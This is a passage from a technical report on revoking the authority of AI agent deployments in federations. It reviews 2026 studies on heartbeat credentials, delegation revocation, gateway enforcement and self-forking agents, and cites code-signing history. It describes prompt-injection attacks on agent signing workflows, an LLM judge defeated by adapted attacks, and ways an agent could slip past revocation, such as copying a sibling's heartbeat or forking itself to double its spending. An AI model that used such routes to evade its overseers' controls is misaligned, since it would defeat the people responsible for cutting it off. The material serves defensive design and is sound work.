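The standard defines no revocation process because members are expected to recheck chains regularly. An authority removes a member by no longer issuing statements about it. Verifiers that have stored the old chain can keep using it until it expires. In this example that can take up to 6 hours, enough time for the abusive deployment to make 43,200 requests. That delay may be tolerable for a university login, but it is much too long here. The operator would need statements that last a few minutes, or its own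 revocation list, which the standard permits.

The operator also has no direct statement about deployment 17 to withdraw. If it drops the organisation, it cuts off all of that organisation's deployments. It can instead reissue its statement about the organisation with a naming constraint, a rule that excludes deployment 17's address. Either way, it has to check for other chains, because a member can have more than one superior, and a deployment with a second valid chain is still a member. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking single delegations between agents, deliberately preserves such alternative chains.

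Issuers certify a member by granting it a trust mark, a signed statement that the member meets certain requirements. The operator publishes a list of which issuers may grant each type of mark. A verifier checks that the issuer is on that list, that the mark names the right member and hasn't expired, and that the signature is valid. It can also query the issuer's status service, which returns "active", "expired", "revoked" or "invalid". Verifiers should always do this for marks without an expiry date.

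Revoking a trust mark leaves the deployment in the federation. Its peers can still find it and verify its keys, but those that require the mark will refuse to work with it. This matches the distinction between admission and certification, except that a trust mark belongs to a member, not to a software version. If each of the 140 deployments held a mark for running version 4.2, the issuer would have to revoke 140 marks. The operator could instead stop recognising that type of mark, which it should do by deleting the type's whole entry. It must not just empty the list of approved issuers, because under the standard an empty list means that anyone may issue the mark. Verifiers should reject marks of any type that isn't listed.

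### Cutting off 140 deployments or one

Revoking version 4.2 at once breaks about 91% of the federation's 19,900 possible connections, which is higher than the share of deployments running it. Two deployments can connect only if both run an accepted version, and the 60 deployments on 4.3 form only 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2). Revoking only the abusive deployment breaks 199 connections, or 1%.

| | Version 4.2 | The abusive deployment |
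|---|---|---|
| Fault | The operator's | The owner's, or an attacker's |
| Possible connections lost | 91% | 1% |
| Evidence | A test that anyone can repeat | Signed messages from its key |
| Notice | Before revocation, if possible | At the moment of revocation |
| Way back | Install 4.3 | Repair, review or appeal |

A grace period is reasonable for 4.2 because its owners did nothing wrong and can fix the problem by upgrading. The operator could publish a signed status of "accepted until Friday at 12:00". All verifiers would then stop accepting 4.2 at the same moment, even if the operator's server was down. The operator should keep the right to bring the deadline forward if someone starts exploiting the flaw. The operator must also make the new version available before announcing the revocation, because the announcement shows attackers where to look.

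Verifiers can reduce the risk during the grace period without breaking every connection. The flaw lets a message from another deployment trigger a tool without approval, so the danger comes from the messages that 4.2 deployments receive. Those deployments could switch off their most sensitive tools for outside requests, while deployments on 4.3 keep accepting messages from them. An attacker might still take over a 4.2 deployment and use it against others, so the deadline should be days away rather than months.

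The abusive deployment should get no grace period, since each extra hour allows another 7,200 requests. A stolen key should also be revoked immediately, because advance notice to the deployment might reach the thief.

### Evidence, notice, appeal and return

The agent projects cover how to revoke in much more detail than when revocation is fair. Clawdentity's list has an optional reason field of up to 280 characters, and its documentation describes no appeal. Sharif requires the platform to record who used the kill switch, when and why. But no one can reverse the decision during the certificate's lifetime, and the agent can resume only with a new certificate. This is sensible after a key theft but harsh on an organisation that the operator cut off by mistake.

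An operator could separate suspension from revocation. One staff member could suspend a deployment within minutes, on incomplete evidence, but the suspension would lapse after 24 hours unless a second person confirmed it, so a mistaken suspension would end even if everyone forgot about it. During the suspension, the deployment might keep limited access. NCFED already has a restricted level, at which a peer can exchange descriptions of its abilities but can't use tools or delegate tasks.

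Signed requests are good evidence because a recipient can give them to the operator, and anyone can check that they were signed with the deployment's key. They don't show whether the owner, a thief or a hidden instruction caused them, and the operator needs to find that out before it restores the owner's access.

A revocation notice should state the rule applied, the evidence, when the revocation starts and what the owner must do to regain access. It must be sent by email or telephone because the deployment has just lost its connections. Reviewers who work for the operator would be judging their own colleagues, so people from other member organisations should hear appeals. Appeals also need a deadline of days rather than weeks.

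A revoked abuser may also return under a new key, which isn't on any revocation list. Under Sharif's draft, a certificate authority must confirm that the applicant controls its claimed domain, but a new domain costs only a few dollars. Checking the legal organisation behind the deployment is slower but more effective. The operator can also limit newcomers, say to 100 requests a day in their first week. The abuser in this example was sending 172,800 a day, so it would gain little by returning. Honest newcomers would face the same limit. In NCFED, two organisations confirm each other's identity outside the protocol before consenting, so an abuser would have to deceive each peer separately.

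### A compromised revoker

Someone who steals the key that signs the revocation list can shut down the federation by adding all 200 deployments to the list. The thief can also restore the abusive deployment by publishing a list that omits it.

A revoker can cause similar harm by accident. Ratify offers no command to revoke everything that one person has issued, because one mistake could stop 10,000 agents. A thief can still write a short program that revokes the credentials one at a time. Outsiders may also be able to abuse automatic revocation. In NCFED, an organisation's central agent expels one of its other agents after repeated failed logins. In an earlier version, an outsider who knew an agent's name could get it expelled by repeatedly failing to log in on purpose. The software no longer counts failures from unfamiliar sources towards expulsion.

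Splitting authority limits what one key can do. Nguyen and Husain's federation confines each certificate authority to its own organisation, and in Ratify each issuer signs a list covering only its own credentials. A central operator can use signature thresholds instead. With five key holders, it might require two signatures to suspend a deployment and three to revoke a version, confirm a revocation or restore a member. Verifiers could also reject any update that suspends more than five deployments within an hour unless it has three signatures.

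The key holders can't sign a new list every five minutes, so the operator needs two kinds of key, as in TUF. The key holders use one kind to sign each decision, and an automated server uses the other to sign a short statement of which list is the latest. An attacker who breaks into the server can hide new revocations for a while but can't cut off an honest member. If verifiers also apply TUF's rollback check to the lists, the attacker can't restore a revoked member at verifiers that have already seen its revocation.

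A public log of decisions makes it harder to abuse revocation in secret. Every revocation and restoration would need an entry with the time, the reason and the signers, and verifiers would ignore any decision without one. The victim of a wrongful revocation could then prove that it happened, although the log wouldn't prevent it. With short-lived credentials and trust chains, an operator can also remove a member by not renewing a statement, which leaves no signed decision to log. A federation that relies on expiry should therefore require the operator to publish a signed reason for each refusal to renew.

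Local override is for cases where the operator is wrong or is forced to act. If a court orders the operator to cut off an organisation that has broken no rule, two members that trust the organisation could record an exception and stay connected to it, provided the law allows this. They would need to have its public key already, or a second authority that vouches for it. Hedberg and colleagues allow a member to belong to several federations, so organisations that share another trust anchor can still verify each other.

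An override also lets a careless administrator keep their deployment in contact with a real abuser, and hidden instructions could spread from that deployment to the rest of the federation. Overrides should therefore name a single peer, expire after a few days and appear in the log, so that other members can decide whether to keep trusting the deployment that made them. Blocking a peer needs none of these conditions, because it exposes nobody else to risk.

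## Experiments on withdrawing authority from AI agents

Even if a platform specifies that revocation takes five minutes, only a test can show whether the agents then stop. Between May and October 2026, researchers published five preprints that test ways to withdraw or limit an agent's authority. Most of the researchers tested their own designs.

### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

An agent often starts other agents to do parts of its work. If the owner shuts down the first agent, the sub-agents may carry on with access tokens that are valid for another hour. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes making their credentials depend on a regular signal from the parent agent. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

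1. The parent derives a key for each sub-agent from its own key. It also issues a credential that ties the sub-agent to the parent's heartbeat key, a separate key used only for the signal.
2. Every 10 seconds the parent signs a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second interval, and sends it to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service's verifier sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
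4. The verifier checks both signatures, checks that the credential belongs to this parent, and refuses any heartbeat more than three intervals old.

The verifier needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it saved earlier. It never contacts a status server, so an attacker can't keep a revoked sub-agent working by blocking the network.

Suppose the parent signs heartbeat 100 at 1,000 seconds. The verifier accepts that heartbeat during intervals 100 to 103, which end at 1,040 seconds. If the owner stops the parent at 1,001 seconds, its sub-agents can continue for 39 seconds. If the owner stops it at 1,009 seconds, they can continue for 31 seconds.

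More generally, let h be the time between heartbeats and W the greatest age that the verifier allows. Heartbeat n belongs to the interval that starts at time nh, and the verifier accepts it until nh + W + h. The parent was still running at time nh, so its sub-agents can last at most W + h after it stops. If the verifier's clock may be slow by up to ε, they get that much longer:

longest acceptance = W + h + ε

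With W = 30 and h = 10, the limit is 40 seconds if the clocks are synchronized and 41 if the verifier's clock is one second slow. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

The main test with language models used five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They were making tool calls continuously when Deochake killed their parent agent. With one-hour tokens under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access, they made 175 more calls over 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds and then none. This test used faster settings, with a 20-second limit instead of the recommended 40. The agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so they could have made about 160 under the recommended limit. In another test, killing the top agent in a four-level hierarchy cut off the other 48 agents within 16 seconds.

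Deochake's headline figure is a 90-fold improvement, from the one hour that an unrevoked token lasts to 40 seconds. Compared with five-minute credentials, the improvement is 7.5-fold. Heartbeats are most useful where a verifier may lose its connection to the operator.

They also make honest agents depend on receiving signals regularly. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Giving sub-agents three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. But by the arithmetic above, a sub-agent that already holds the next three heartbeats can continue for up to 70 seconds after its parent stops, unless the owner can reach the verifiers and replace the key.

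The design looks weakest at cutting off one sub-agent while its siblings keep running. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but a heartbeat doesn't identify its recipient, so the sub-agent could copy one from a sibling and pass every check. That would be a serious flaw in a federation, where the operator needs to remove one abusive deployment out of 200. The operator could fix it by using a separate heartbeat key for each deployment. At the speed Deochake measured, signing 200 heartbeats would take about 10 milliseconds.

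The 40 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice the misbehaviour. A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing valid heartbeats until the verifiers receive a replacement key over the network.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Stopping a parent agent cuts off every agent below it, which is too much if some of them also work for another parent. Suppose a company authorises a scheduling agent, A, and a billing agent, B. Both delegate work to a shared payment agent, C, which delegates to D, an agent at another organisation. The graph has five delegations: company → A, company → B, A → C, B → C and C → D.

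The company now withdraws A → C. A system that revokes C and everything below it would also stop the payments that B legitimately ordered. *VERA* gives a rule for finding the agents that should lose their authority:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the graph, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from the company by following delegations. The backslash means "without". In this example, reach(G) contains A, B, C and D. After the company removes A → C, all four are still reachable because C has another path through B, so T is empty and no agent loses authority.

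If the company withdraws both A → C and B → C, then C and D become unreachable, so T = {C, D}. A program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph would get an empty set both times and revoke nobody. In tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 cases. An operator that revokes several delegations during an incident therefore has to process them together.

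Revocation can also stop too early. If B had never delegated access to C, withdrawing A's delegation to C should remove access from both C and D. A system that follows delegations only within the company's own records would revoke C's access but leave D's in place.

The researchers tested these rules on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 recorded runs and 2,000 signed delegations. For each run, a verifier checked a proof that the list of agents losing authority was correct, and all 500 proofs passed. In 320 cases, the agent at the end of the withdrawn delegation had another valid path of delegation. The rule kept that agent in all 320 cases, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation removed it every time.

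In a replay of 1,960 single withdrawals, the rule gave the right answer every time. Revoking everything below the point of withdrawal was right in 35.7% of cases, and using only one organisation's records was right in 49.0%. The single-organisation method missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed an organisational boundary.

The perfect scores show only that the software applies the rule correctly and that the proofs work, because the rule itself defines the right answer. Rechecking the complete graph also scored 100%, and the proofs were still about two-thirds the size of the complete signed graph. The 500 runs were repeats of only 25 combinations, 13 of which contained a shared agent. There is some evidence that agents are shared in practice. The researchers extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had at least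 one agent with more than one parent. However, these graphs show the flow of the program and may not match real delegations.

The rule is right only if one valid path is enough. If a payment needs approval from both A and B, it should stop when either withdraws. The company's reason for withdrawing A → C also matters. If C had started stealing money, the company should revoke C itself rather than leave it active through B. A notice that withdraws a delegation should therefore include the reason, so that whoever controls the remaining path can reconsider it.

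### Proof that a revocation has taken effect

A correct list of agents to revoke has no effect if the gateways in front of the tools never apply it, as Liu and colleagues found when they cut the link between one of their two receivers and its gateways. They also proved that no monitor can reliably detect such a failure from delivery and storage records alone. Two runs can have different outcomes even though both receivers confirm in each that they have stored the notice. In one run, every gateway then blocks the revoked agent. In the other, a broken link leaves one gateway with the old permission, and the agent uses it to delete a file. The delivery and storage records are identical, so a monitor that relies only on them must give the same result for both runs and will be wrong about one.

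The researchers ran the experiment on 16 cloud machines and used Keycloak, an open-source login server, to issue the revocations. Each of the 30 rounds had a normal phase, a phase with the link blocked and a recovery phase, with 225 calls in each. The gateways refused all 6,750 calls in the normal phases. With the link blocked, they allowed 3,360 of 6,750, and each allowed call created a file or a database row. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways again refused every call. A second run on newly set up machines gave the same counts, as expected given the fixed layout.

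Another test used an agent that chose its own next step. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini and attempted ten tasks from a public benchmark, twice in each condition. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. When revocation worked normally, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. When the notice was stored but not applied, it made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 changes to files or databases followed. The difference in the number of calls suggests that refusals made the agent give up early. The agent wasn't very capable, though, and passed the benchmark's checks in only 4 of 60 runs.

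A receipt from every gateway doesn't prove that a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues built eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A monitor that considered a revocation complete once it was stored wrongly approved the other seven. One that waited for a receipt from every gateway wrongly approved five, because it didn't check what happened afterwards. The researchers' own monitor also waited for a set period and looked for forbidden changes, and it judged all eight cases correctly. An operator could do something similar by asking a sample of members to send harmless requests under the revoked credential and confirm that nothing happens.

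### Agents that replace, copy or restore themselves

Revoking an agent's authority requires identifying the agent, which is harder when it can edit its own code. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and creates two altered copies of itself. If a reviewer checks each copy separately and gives it the original's permissions, the two copies can spend 200 units between them.

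Their design gives each version of the agent its own identity, and a ledger outside the agent's control records what that version may do. The ledger handles each kind of change differently:

- **Replacement.** The ledger deactivates the old version and activates the new one in a single step. Even if the machine crashes halfway, both versions can never be active together.
- **Forking.** The copies share whatever authority the original has left. If it has spent 40 of its 100 units, two copies could get 35 and 25, but not 60 each. In the prototype, only one copy can inherit each permission.
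- **Rollback.** An agent that returns to its earlier code gets a new identity and needs new approval. It doesn't get back money it has already spent or permissions that someone has revoked.

The rollback rule matters when an administrator reinstalls a certified version, such as 4.2, because the files have the same digest as before but the deployment's old admission may no longer be valid.

Each version also carries identifiers for all its ancestors. When someone revokes an ancestor, the ledger adds its identifier to a permanent list, and the program that controls access to the tools refuses any descendant that carries it. A copy that was offline at the time is also refused, because it has to pass the same check when it reconnects. Even a harmless descendant needs a new, independent grant to continue. This is stricter than *VERA*, which lets an agent continue through an existing second path.

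Zhu and Wang replayed 32 test cases through two versions of the interface and got the expected answer in all 64 replays, including 36 refusals. The prototype also passed 16 tests that crashed it partway through a change and 32 tests with competing requests. Zhu and Wang then connected it to two public systems for self-modifying agents, and it reproduced all 32 decisions.

These results show that the prototype follows its rules in cases the researchers chose. The prototype doesn't verify public-key signatures or check who is calling it, so a real platform would have to add both. The guarantees also hold only if every protected action passes through the access check. For example, an agent with an unrecorded database password could bypass the ledger.

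### Hardware keys for agents that sign commits and releases

In 2008, an attacker got malicious packages signed with Red Hat's key even though hardware kept the key itself safe. The same can happen if an operator lets an AI agent request release signatures. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested a design that protects both the key and its use.

Before the agent reads any outside content, the operator registers the digest of the file it may sign. The signing server then rejects any file with a different digest. If the operator can't know the digest in advance, a person must approve the request. A second language model also checks whether the request fits the original instructions. In the tests, each session allowed at most 15 signatures and expired after five minutes, so the agent's authority ended even if nobody revoked it.

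The main experiment had 144 prompt-injection cases, 48 for each of three models. Without the protections, 26 attacks succeeded (18.1%). With the full design, none succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 2.6%.

The 18.1% attack success rate combines two baselines. In 108 attacks, the attacker wanted an unauthorised signature, and the baseline kept the key protected but switched off the other checks. Eighteen of these attacks succeeded (16.7%), so protecting the key alone isn't enough. The other 36 attacks targeted the key itself, which their baseline stored in an ordinary file, and eight succeeded. The full design stops these attacks because it has no key file to read.

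Sambrook and Sovio left out a fourth model because it fell for only one of 48 attacks. Including it would lower the baseline to 14.1%. With the protections in place, the agents still completed all 20 of the harmless tasks they attempted.

The weakest protection was the language model acting as judge, which blocked none of 60 attacks adapted to get past it. Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on the registered digest where there is one and on human approval where there isn't. But their tests hardly examined human approval. Nobody answered the approval requests during attacks, so they timed out and counted as blocked, and the test program automatically approved those made during harmless tasks. The tests therefore don't show whether a busy engineer would spot the bad request among 50 good ones.

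Registering digests suits release signing because the package exists before anyone signs it. Even with the judge, a signature on a real security chip took about 1.4 seconds, which hardly matters for a release every few weeks. But registering digests doesn't replace independent rebuilds, because the operator could register the digest of a package that was already poisoned. Sambrook and Sovio also assume that nobody has taken over the core of the signing machine's operating system.

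### Who ran the tests and whom they trusted

| Study | Researchers | Main test set-up | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deochake | One researcher at SentinelOne, a security company | One workstation with simulated networks | The authority at the top of the hierarchy |
| *VERA* | Three independent researchers | Recorded workflows, replayed in software | Each organisation that signs delegations |
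| Liu and colleagues | Two of the *VERA* researchers and one from Nanchang Hangkong University | 16 machines in one cloud region | The receivers and the records of effects |
| Zhu and Wang | Two researchers at Accentrust, both also at US universities | A prototype ledger and two public agent systems | The ledger and the access check |
| Sambrook and Sovio | Two researchers at Huawei, one also at the French school EPITA | One signing server and three main models | The operator |

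The five preprints come from four groups, since *VERA* and the gateway study share two researchers. It is unclear whether anyone outside these groups has repeated the experiments. Liu and colleagues repeated their own experiment. They also simulated a heartbeat scheme modelled on Deochake's, which is the nearest thing to an outside check. The scheme failed their criteria because it sent too many messages and left no positive record that a revocation had taken place. But they tested a simplified model, not Deochake's software.

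None of the main tests used a real federation. The organisations in *VERA* are labels in a program, and one team controlled all 16 machines in the gateway study. The experiments therefore give good evidence about how the mechanisms behave when everyone follows the protocol, but very little about administrators who delay an update or dispute a revocation.

These experiments provide even less evidence about a compromised operator. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a simulation of 1,000 gateways in which a chosen 20% did not receive the operator's revocation notices. Gateways that could also get missed notices from their peers or a readable log allowed an average of 0.9 calls each after the revocation, compared with 50.5 for gateways that relied on checking a signed log at intervals. When half the gateways missed the operator's notices, the first method still allowed only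 1.7 calls each, but it exceeded the limit on messages the researchers had set in advance.

The simulated operator could withhold a revocation but couldn't forge one. A thief with the operator's key could do both, and could also cut off honest members. Testing this attack would require several organisations to run their own deployments while an outside team used the operator's real keys against them. The test should measure how many honest members the team can disconnect, and how long the others take to notice and restore their connections.

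## How revocation has worked in systems already in use

The experiments on AI agents did not include people who report abuse late, choose the wrong revocation date or never learn that a key has been revoked. These problems are common in older systems, and researchers have measured their effects. The best evidence comes from code signing on Windows, where certificate authorities issue certificates to software publishers and are supposed to revoke them after abuse.

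### How often authorities revoked abused certificates

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) started from antivirus reports on about a million malicious files that carried signatures, and examined 189 whose signatures were correct. Attackers had signed these files using 111 certificates. Authorities had revoked 27 of the certificates (24%).

The revocation rate depended heavily on how the attacker got the certificate. Authorities had revoked 80% of those issued to shell companies, 41% of those issued to impostors who used a real company's name, and only 15% of those with keys that were probably stolen. Revoking a stolen certificate can also invalidate its owner's legitimate programs, which may partly explain why authorities were reluctant to do it. Many owners also didn't know about the theft. Of the eight publishers who confirmed to the researchers that the certificates were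 theirs, five had been unaware of the abuse.

A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It found 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities on malware, of which the authorities had revoked 2,072 (18%). Of the 228,206 malware files signed with these certificates, 91,346 (40%) still passed Microsoft's signature check, which includes a check for revocation. This is good evidence that the problem persists, but not that the revocation rate has fallen since 2017, because the earlier sample of 111 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points and the two studies collected their files differently.

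An operator should be able to revoke deployments more effectively than certificate authorities revoke certificates, because members of a federation can forward the signed requests they receive, while a certificate authority doesn't see the files its customers sign. This advantage mostly disappears when a thief uses a stolen key quietly, since the traffic looks like the owner's. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft.

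### Where the delay came from

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured revocation delays in *The Broken Shield* by checking 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. Certificate authorities added 2,617 certificates to the lists in that time, and the researchers matched 254 of them to signed malware. Those certificates appeared on a list a median of 38 days, and a mean of 171 days, after the malware was first detected. The longest delay was more than four years. Industry rules allowed authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them.

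These figures are optimistic because they leave out certificates that nobody revoked. *Certified Malware* tried to include them, using a statistical method that allows for certificates still in use at the end of a study. It estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years.

Very little of the delay came from distributing the lists, because most of the working lists came out every day. The authorities either heard about the malware late or took longer to act than the rules allowed.

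*The Broken Shield* also estimated how much abuse nobody had noticed, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one observer finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and p cases appear in both sets, then the total is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ / p

The researchers applied this to data from Symantec, a security company, and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. On a weekly average, at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates were in use on malware at any one time, about 2.7 times the number found in the two sources combined.

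An operator could use the same formula. Suppose one monitor finds 20 abusive deployments, another finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the monitors found 29, so they have probably missed 21. If the monitors share tips, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

### Revocation dates that left malware valid

Windows programs often carry a trusted timestamp, which keeps them valid after the publisher's certificate expires. An authority that revokes the certificate therefore has to choose a date, and only files signed before that date stay valid.

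Suppose a thief steals a publisher's signing key on 1 March and signs malware on 5 March, but the certificate authority believes the theft happened on 10 March. If it revokes the certificate as of 10 March, the malware's signature remains valid. The safe choice is to backdate the revocation to the day the certificate was issued, but this also invalidates every legitimate program the publisher signed with that key.

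Certificate authorities have often set the revocation date too late. Zhao and colleagues checked 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware and found that 322 (24%) had a revocation date later than the earliest abuse, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid. In *Certified Malware*, the date was too late for 7 of 27 revoked certificates (26%).

*The Broken Shield* gives a much lower figure, 45 of 891, but it counted revoked certificates in general, including many with no known malware. Those 45 left 250 malicious files valid, and the largest error was 1,019 days. The paper's summary instead gives 62 certificates and 402 files.

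An agent platform's operator can avoid guessing when its signing key was stolen. It publishes a new version every few weeks and knows the digest of each one, so after a theft it can publish a list of the genuine releases and tell verifiers to reject everything else the old key signed. A certificate authority can't do this for its customers because it has no record of what they signed. The operator's list has to be complete, because if it omits a hotfix made for three members, verifiers will reject the hotfix and those members will lose it.

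### Certificates that nobody can revoke

A certificate authority cannot always revoke an abused certificate. Windows accepts a revocation only if the authority signs it with the same intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Some authorities follow a standard that requires them to destroy an intermediate certificate's private key when the certificate expires. After that, they can no longer sign a revocation that Windows will accept, and the signatures on timestamped malware stay valid indefinitely.

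Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions, including 411 from authorities that had gone out of business. One large authority confirmed that it couldn't revoke a certificate the researchers had reported, because the intermediate certificate had expired. The number of ghost certificates will keep growing as more intermediate certificates expire.

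TUF mostly avoids this problem because the root role can authorize a new key to sign status statements. A platform that ties each status statement to the original issuer's key would still have the problem. Operators also need a plan for shutting down, since 200 deployments may still be running when nobody is left to sign status statements.

Ordinary neglect also undermined revocation. *The Broken Shield* found 788 certificates with no address for checking revocation, and 13 revocation lists and 15 status servers that the researchers could not reach. Certificate authorities had added 278 certificates to a revocation list and later removed them, in at least one case because a faulty system dropped expired certificates. Another 19 certificates were listed as revoked but reported as valid by the live status server, and Windows accepted the server's answer.

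Most of these faults were dangerous only because Windows fails open and runs the program without a warning. That policy suits an operating system that must run old programs on offline machines. Agent deployments are online whenever they communicate with one another, so their verifiers can be much stricter. The contradictory answers would be a problem under any policy, and an operator that publishes status in two places should have a program check that the two match.

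### Abusers who came back under a similar name

Certificate authorities are supposed to refuse new certificates to anyone who has knowingly signed malware. In one case from Zhao and colleagues, the authority Sectigo revoked two certificates after antivirus programs detected an attacker's malware, and the attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities.

Many holders of abused certificates made small changes to a company's name, such as using a different abbreviation for "limited company", replacing a capital I with a lowercase l, or inserting a character that looks like a space. The researchers grouped abused certificates by shared keys and similar names, and found 3,484 holders with more than one abused certificate. For 315 of these holders, certificate authorities had revoked some of the certificates used on malware and left others active.

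This finding probably applies to agent platforms almost unchanged, since their operators also have to decide whether a new applicant is an old abuser. The authorities charged hundreds of dollars for a certificate, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between an authority's price and how many of its certificates attackers abused, so enrolment fees are unlikely to keep abusers out. Comparing company registration numbers would catch the altered spellings, but not a newly registered shell company.

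### Web browsers and shorter certificates

Browsers had similar trouble with live status checks. Kim and colleagues cite earlier measurements of web certificates, which found that revocation was slow, distributing revocation lists was burdensome, and some software didn't check them. The main study of browsers, from 2015, tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Many didn't check revocation properly, and none of the mobile browsers checked at all. Chrome's own built-in list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

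Browser makers and certificate authorities have since relied more on expiry. In April 2025 they agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, switched off its live status service in August 2025, partly because the queries let it see which sites people were visiting. It still publishes revocation lists and also offers certificates that last about six days. Firefox has moved to a compressed revocation list stored on the user's computer.

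The privacy argument applies directly to federations, but the web's certificate lifetimes are a poorer fit. A federation of 200 deployments can renew its certificates every few minutes, whereas certificate authorities would be overloaded if every website did so. Expiry helps only with admission credentials, because timestamped releases remain valid after their certificates expire.

### Two outages that disabled legitimate software

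Mozilla signed all Firefox add-ons, the small programs that extend the browser, using an intermediate certificate that expired on 4 May 2019. Each copy of Firefox checked its installed add-ons about once a day, and at its next check it disabled nearly all of them, although they were harmless and nobody had revoked anything.

Mozilla sent out a new certificate within hours, through a channel it normally used for experiments. Users who had switched that channel off had to wait for a new version of Firefox, which Mozilla began releasing the next day. Mozilla's review afterwards called for better tracking of everything in Firefox that can expire, and for a way to push urgent fixes when other parts have failed.

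The same accident could happen on an agent platform, and it could do more harm there because a deployment may be in the middle of other organisations' work. The existing add-ons would have kept working under Morphir's rule that expired metadata blocks only new installations.

Apple's outage on 12 November 2020 came from a live check of developers' certificates. When someone opened a program on a Mac, the operating system could contact an Apple server to confirm that the certificate was still valid. If the Mac couldn't reach the server, it opened the program anyway. That day, as Apple released a new version of macOS, the server was reachable but very slow. Macs kept waiting for a response, and for several hours many people's non-Apple programs took minutes to open or didn't open at all. Disconnecting from the internet solved the problem.

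Apple stopped recording users' internet addresses during these checks. It also promised an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failures and a setting to opt out.

A verifier with a sensible rule for a missing revocation status can still fail when the status arrives late. Agent platforms need a short time limit, perhaps one or two seconds, after which the verifier treats the status as missing and follows its usual rule. Switching the status server off won't reveal this fault, so the operator also has to test with a server that answers after 30 seconds.

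### How many people check signatures

No one seems to have reliably measured how many people check signatures or provenance when they install packages. A repository can count the signatures that publishers upload, but the check happens on the user's machine, where the repository can't record it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that few users checked older kinds of signature. When PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023, it reported that publishers had used 1,069 different keys in the previous three years, and that only 36% of those keys allowed a meaningful check at the time. Newer systems such as Sigstore remove the work of finding keys, but the few available adoption figures count publishers, so they don't show whether users check signatures.

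Security software has also skipped the check. For *Certified Malware*, researchers took five unsigned ransomware programs that nearly all antivirus products detected, and attached signatures copied from other files. The signatures were invalid because they didn't match the programs. Even so, 34 products missed at least one of the ten altered files, and three of those products missed eight. The average detection rate fell by about 21%. Attackers still use this trick. Of the 1.33 million signed malware files that Zhao and colleagues collected, about 82% had a signature that was malformed or didn't match the file.

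Signature checking therefore can't be optional. If the platform's installer rejects any release with a bad signature, administrators don't have to remember to check, and the operator can test the installer with deliberately damaged signatures before each release.

### Servers that block one another on Mastodon and Pleroma

In all these systems, a central body decides what to revoke. The Fediverse, a group of independently run social media servers that exchange messages, has no such body. Mastodon and Pleroma are its most widely used server programs. An administrator who objects to another server can "defederate" from it, which blocks all messages between the two.

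*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) studied 214 of these blocks from 2021 and 2022. It analyzed 258 accounts on 71 blocked servers and 150 accounts on 52 blocking servers. Each account had earlier replied to someone on the other side. (The paper's introduction gives larger totals, 661 accounts on 275 servers.) The study paired each account with a similar one that no block had affected, and compared the 91 days before the block with the 91 days after.

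On the blocked servers, a typical account's activity dropped from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, while its matched account was at 22.8 after the block. The 95% interval for the effect is a fall of 11% to 31%, so the decline is fairly certain. There was no clear effect on the blocking servers, but the interval runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of 7%, so a substantial drop there can't be ruled out.

An automated classifier also scored how rude or disrespectful each post was, and the scores didn't change detectably on either side. The software doesn't notify users when they are blocked, so the blocked users may not have known why they were blocked, or even that they had been.

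For agent platforms, the drop in activity is less relevant than the toxicity result. People post less when they lose part of their audience, whereas an agent that runs on a schedule will probably send its remaining peers as many requests as before. On toxicity, blocking protects the server that blocks, but there is no sign that it improves anyone's behaviour towards the rest of the network. A member that blocks an abusive deployment therefore still needs to tell the operator, and the operator needs to tell the owner what went wrong.

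The study is weaker evidence about what happens when the whole federation cuts off a deployment. It excluded accounts whose servers were involved in blocks on several different days, so the servers that almost everyone blocks probably contribute little to the results.

Many blocks also seem to be short-lived. The researchers dropped 1,347 of 7,445 recorded blocks because they stayed on the public list for less than 92 days. Some of these may only reflect gaps in the records, but others probably ended because a quarrel ended or an administrator corrected a mistake. If so, local blocks on an agent platform should be easy to undo, and a block that one member imposed last year isn't strong evidence against a deployment today.

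### Cloudflare and Perplexity

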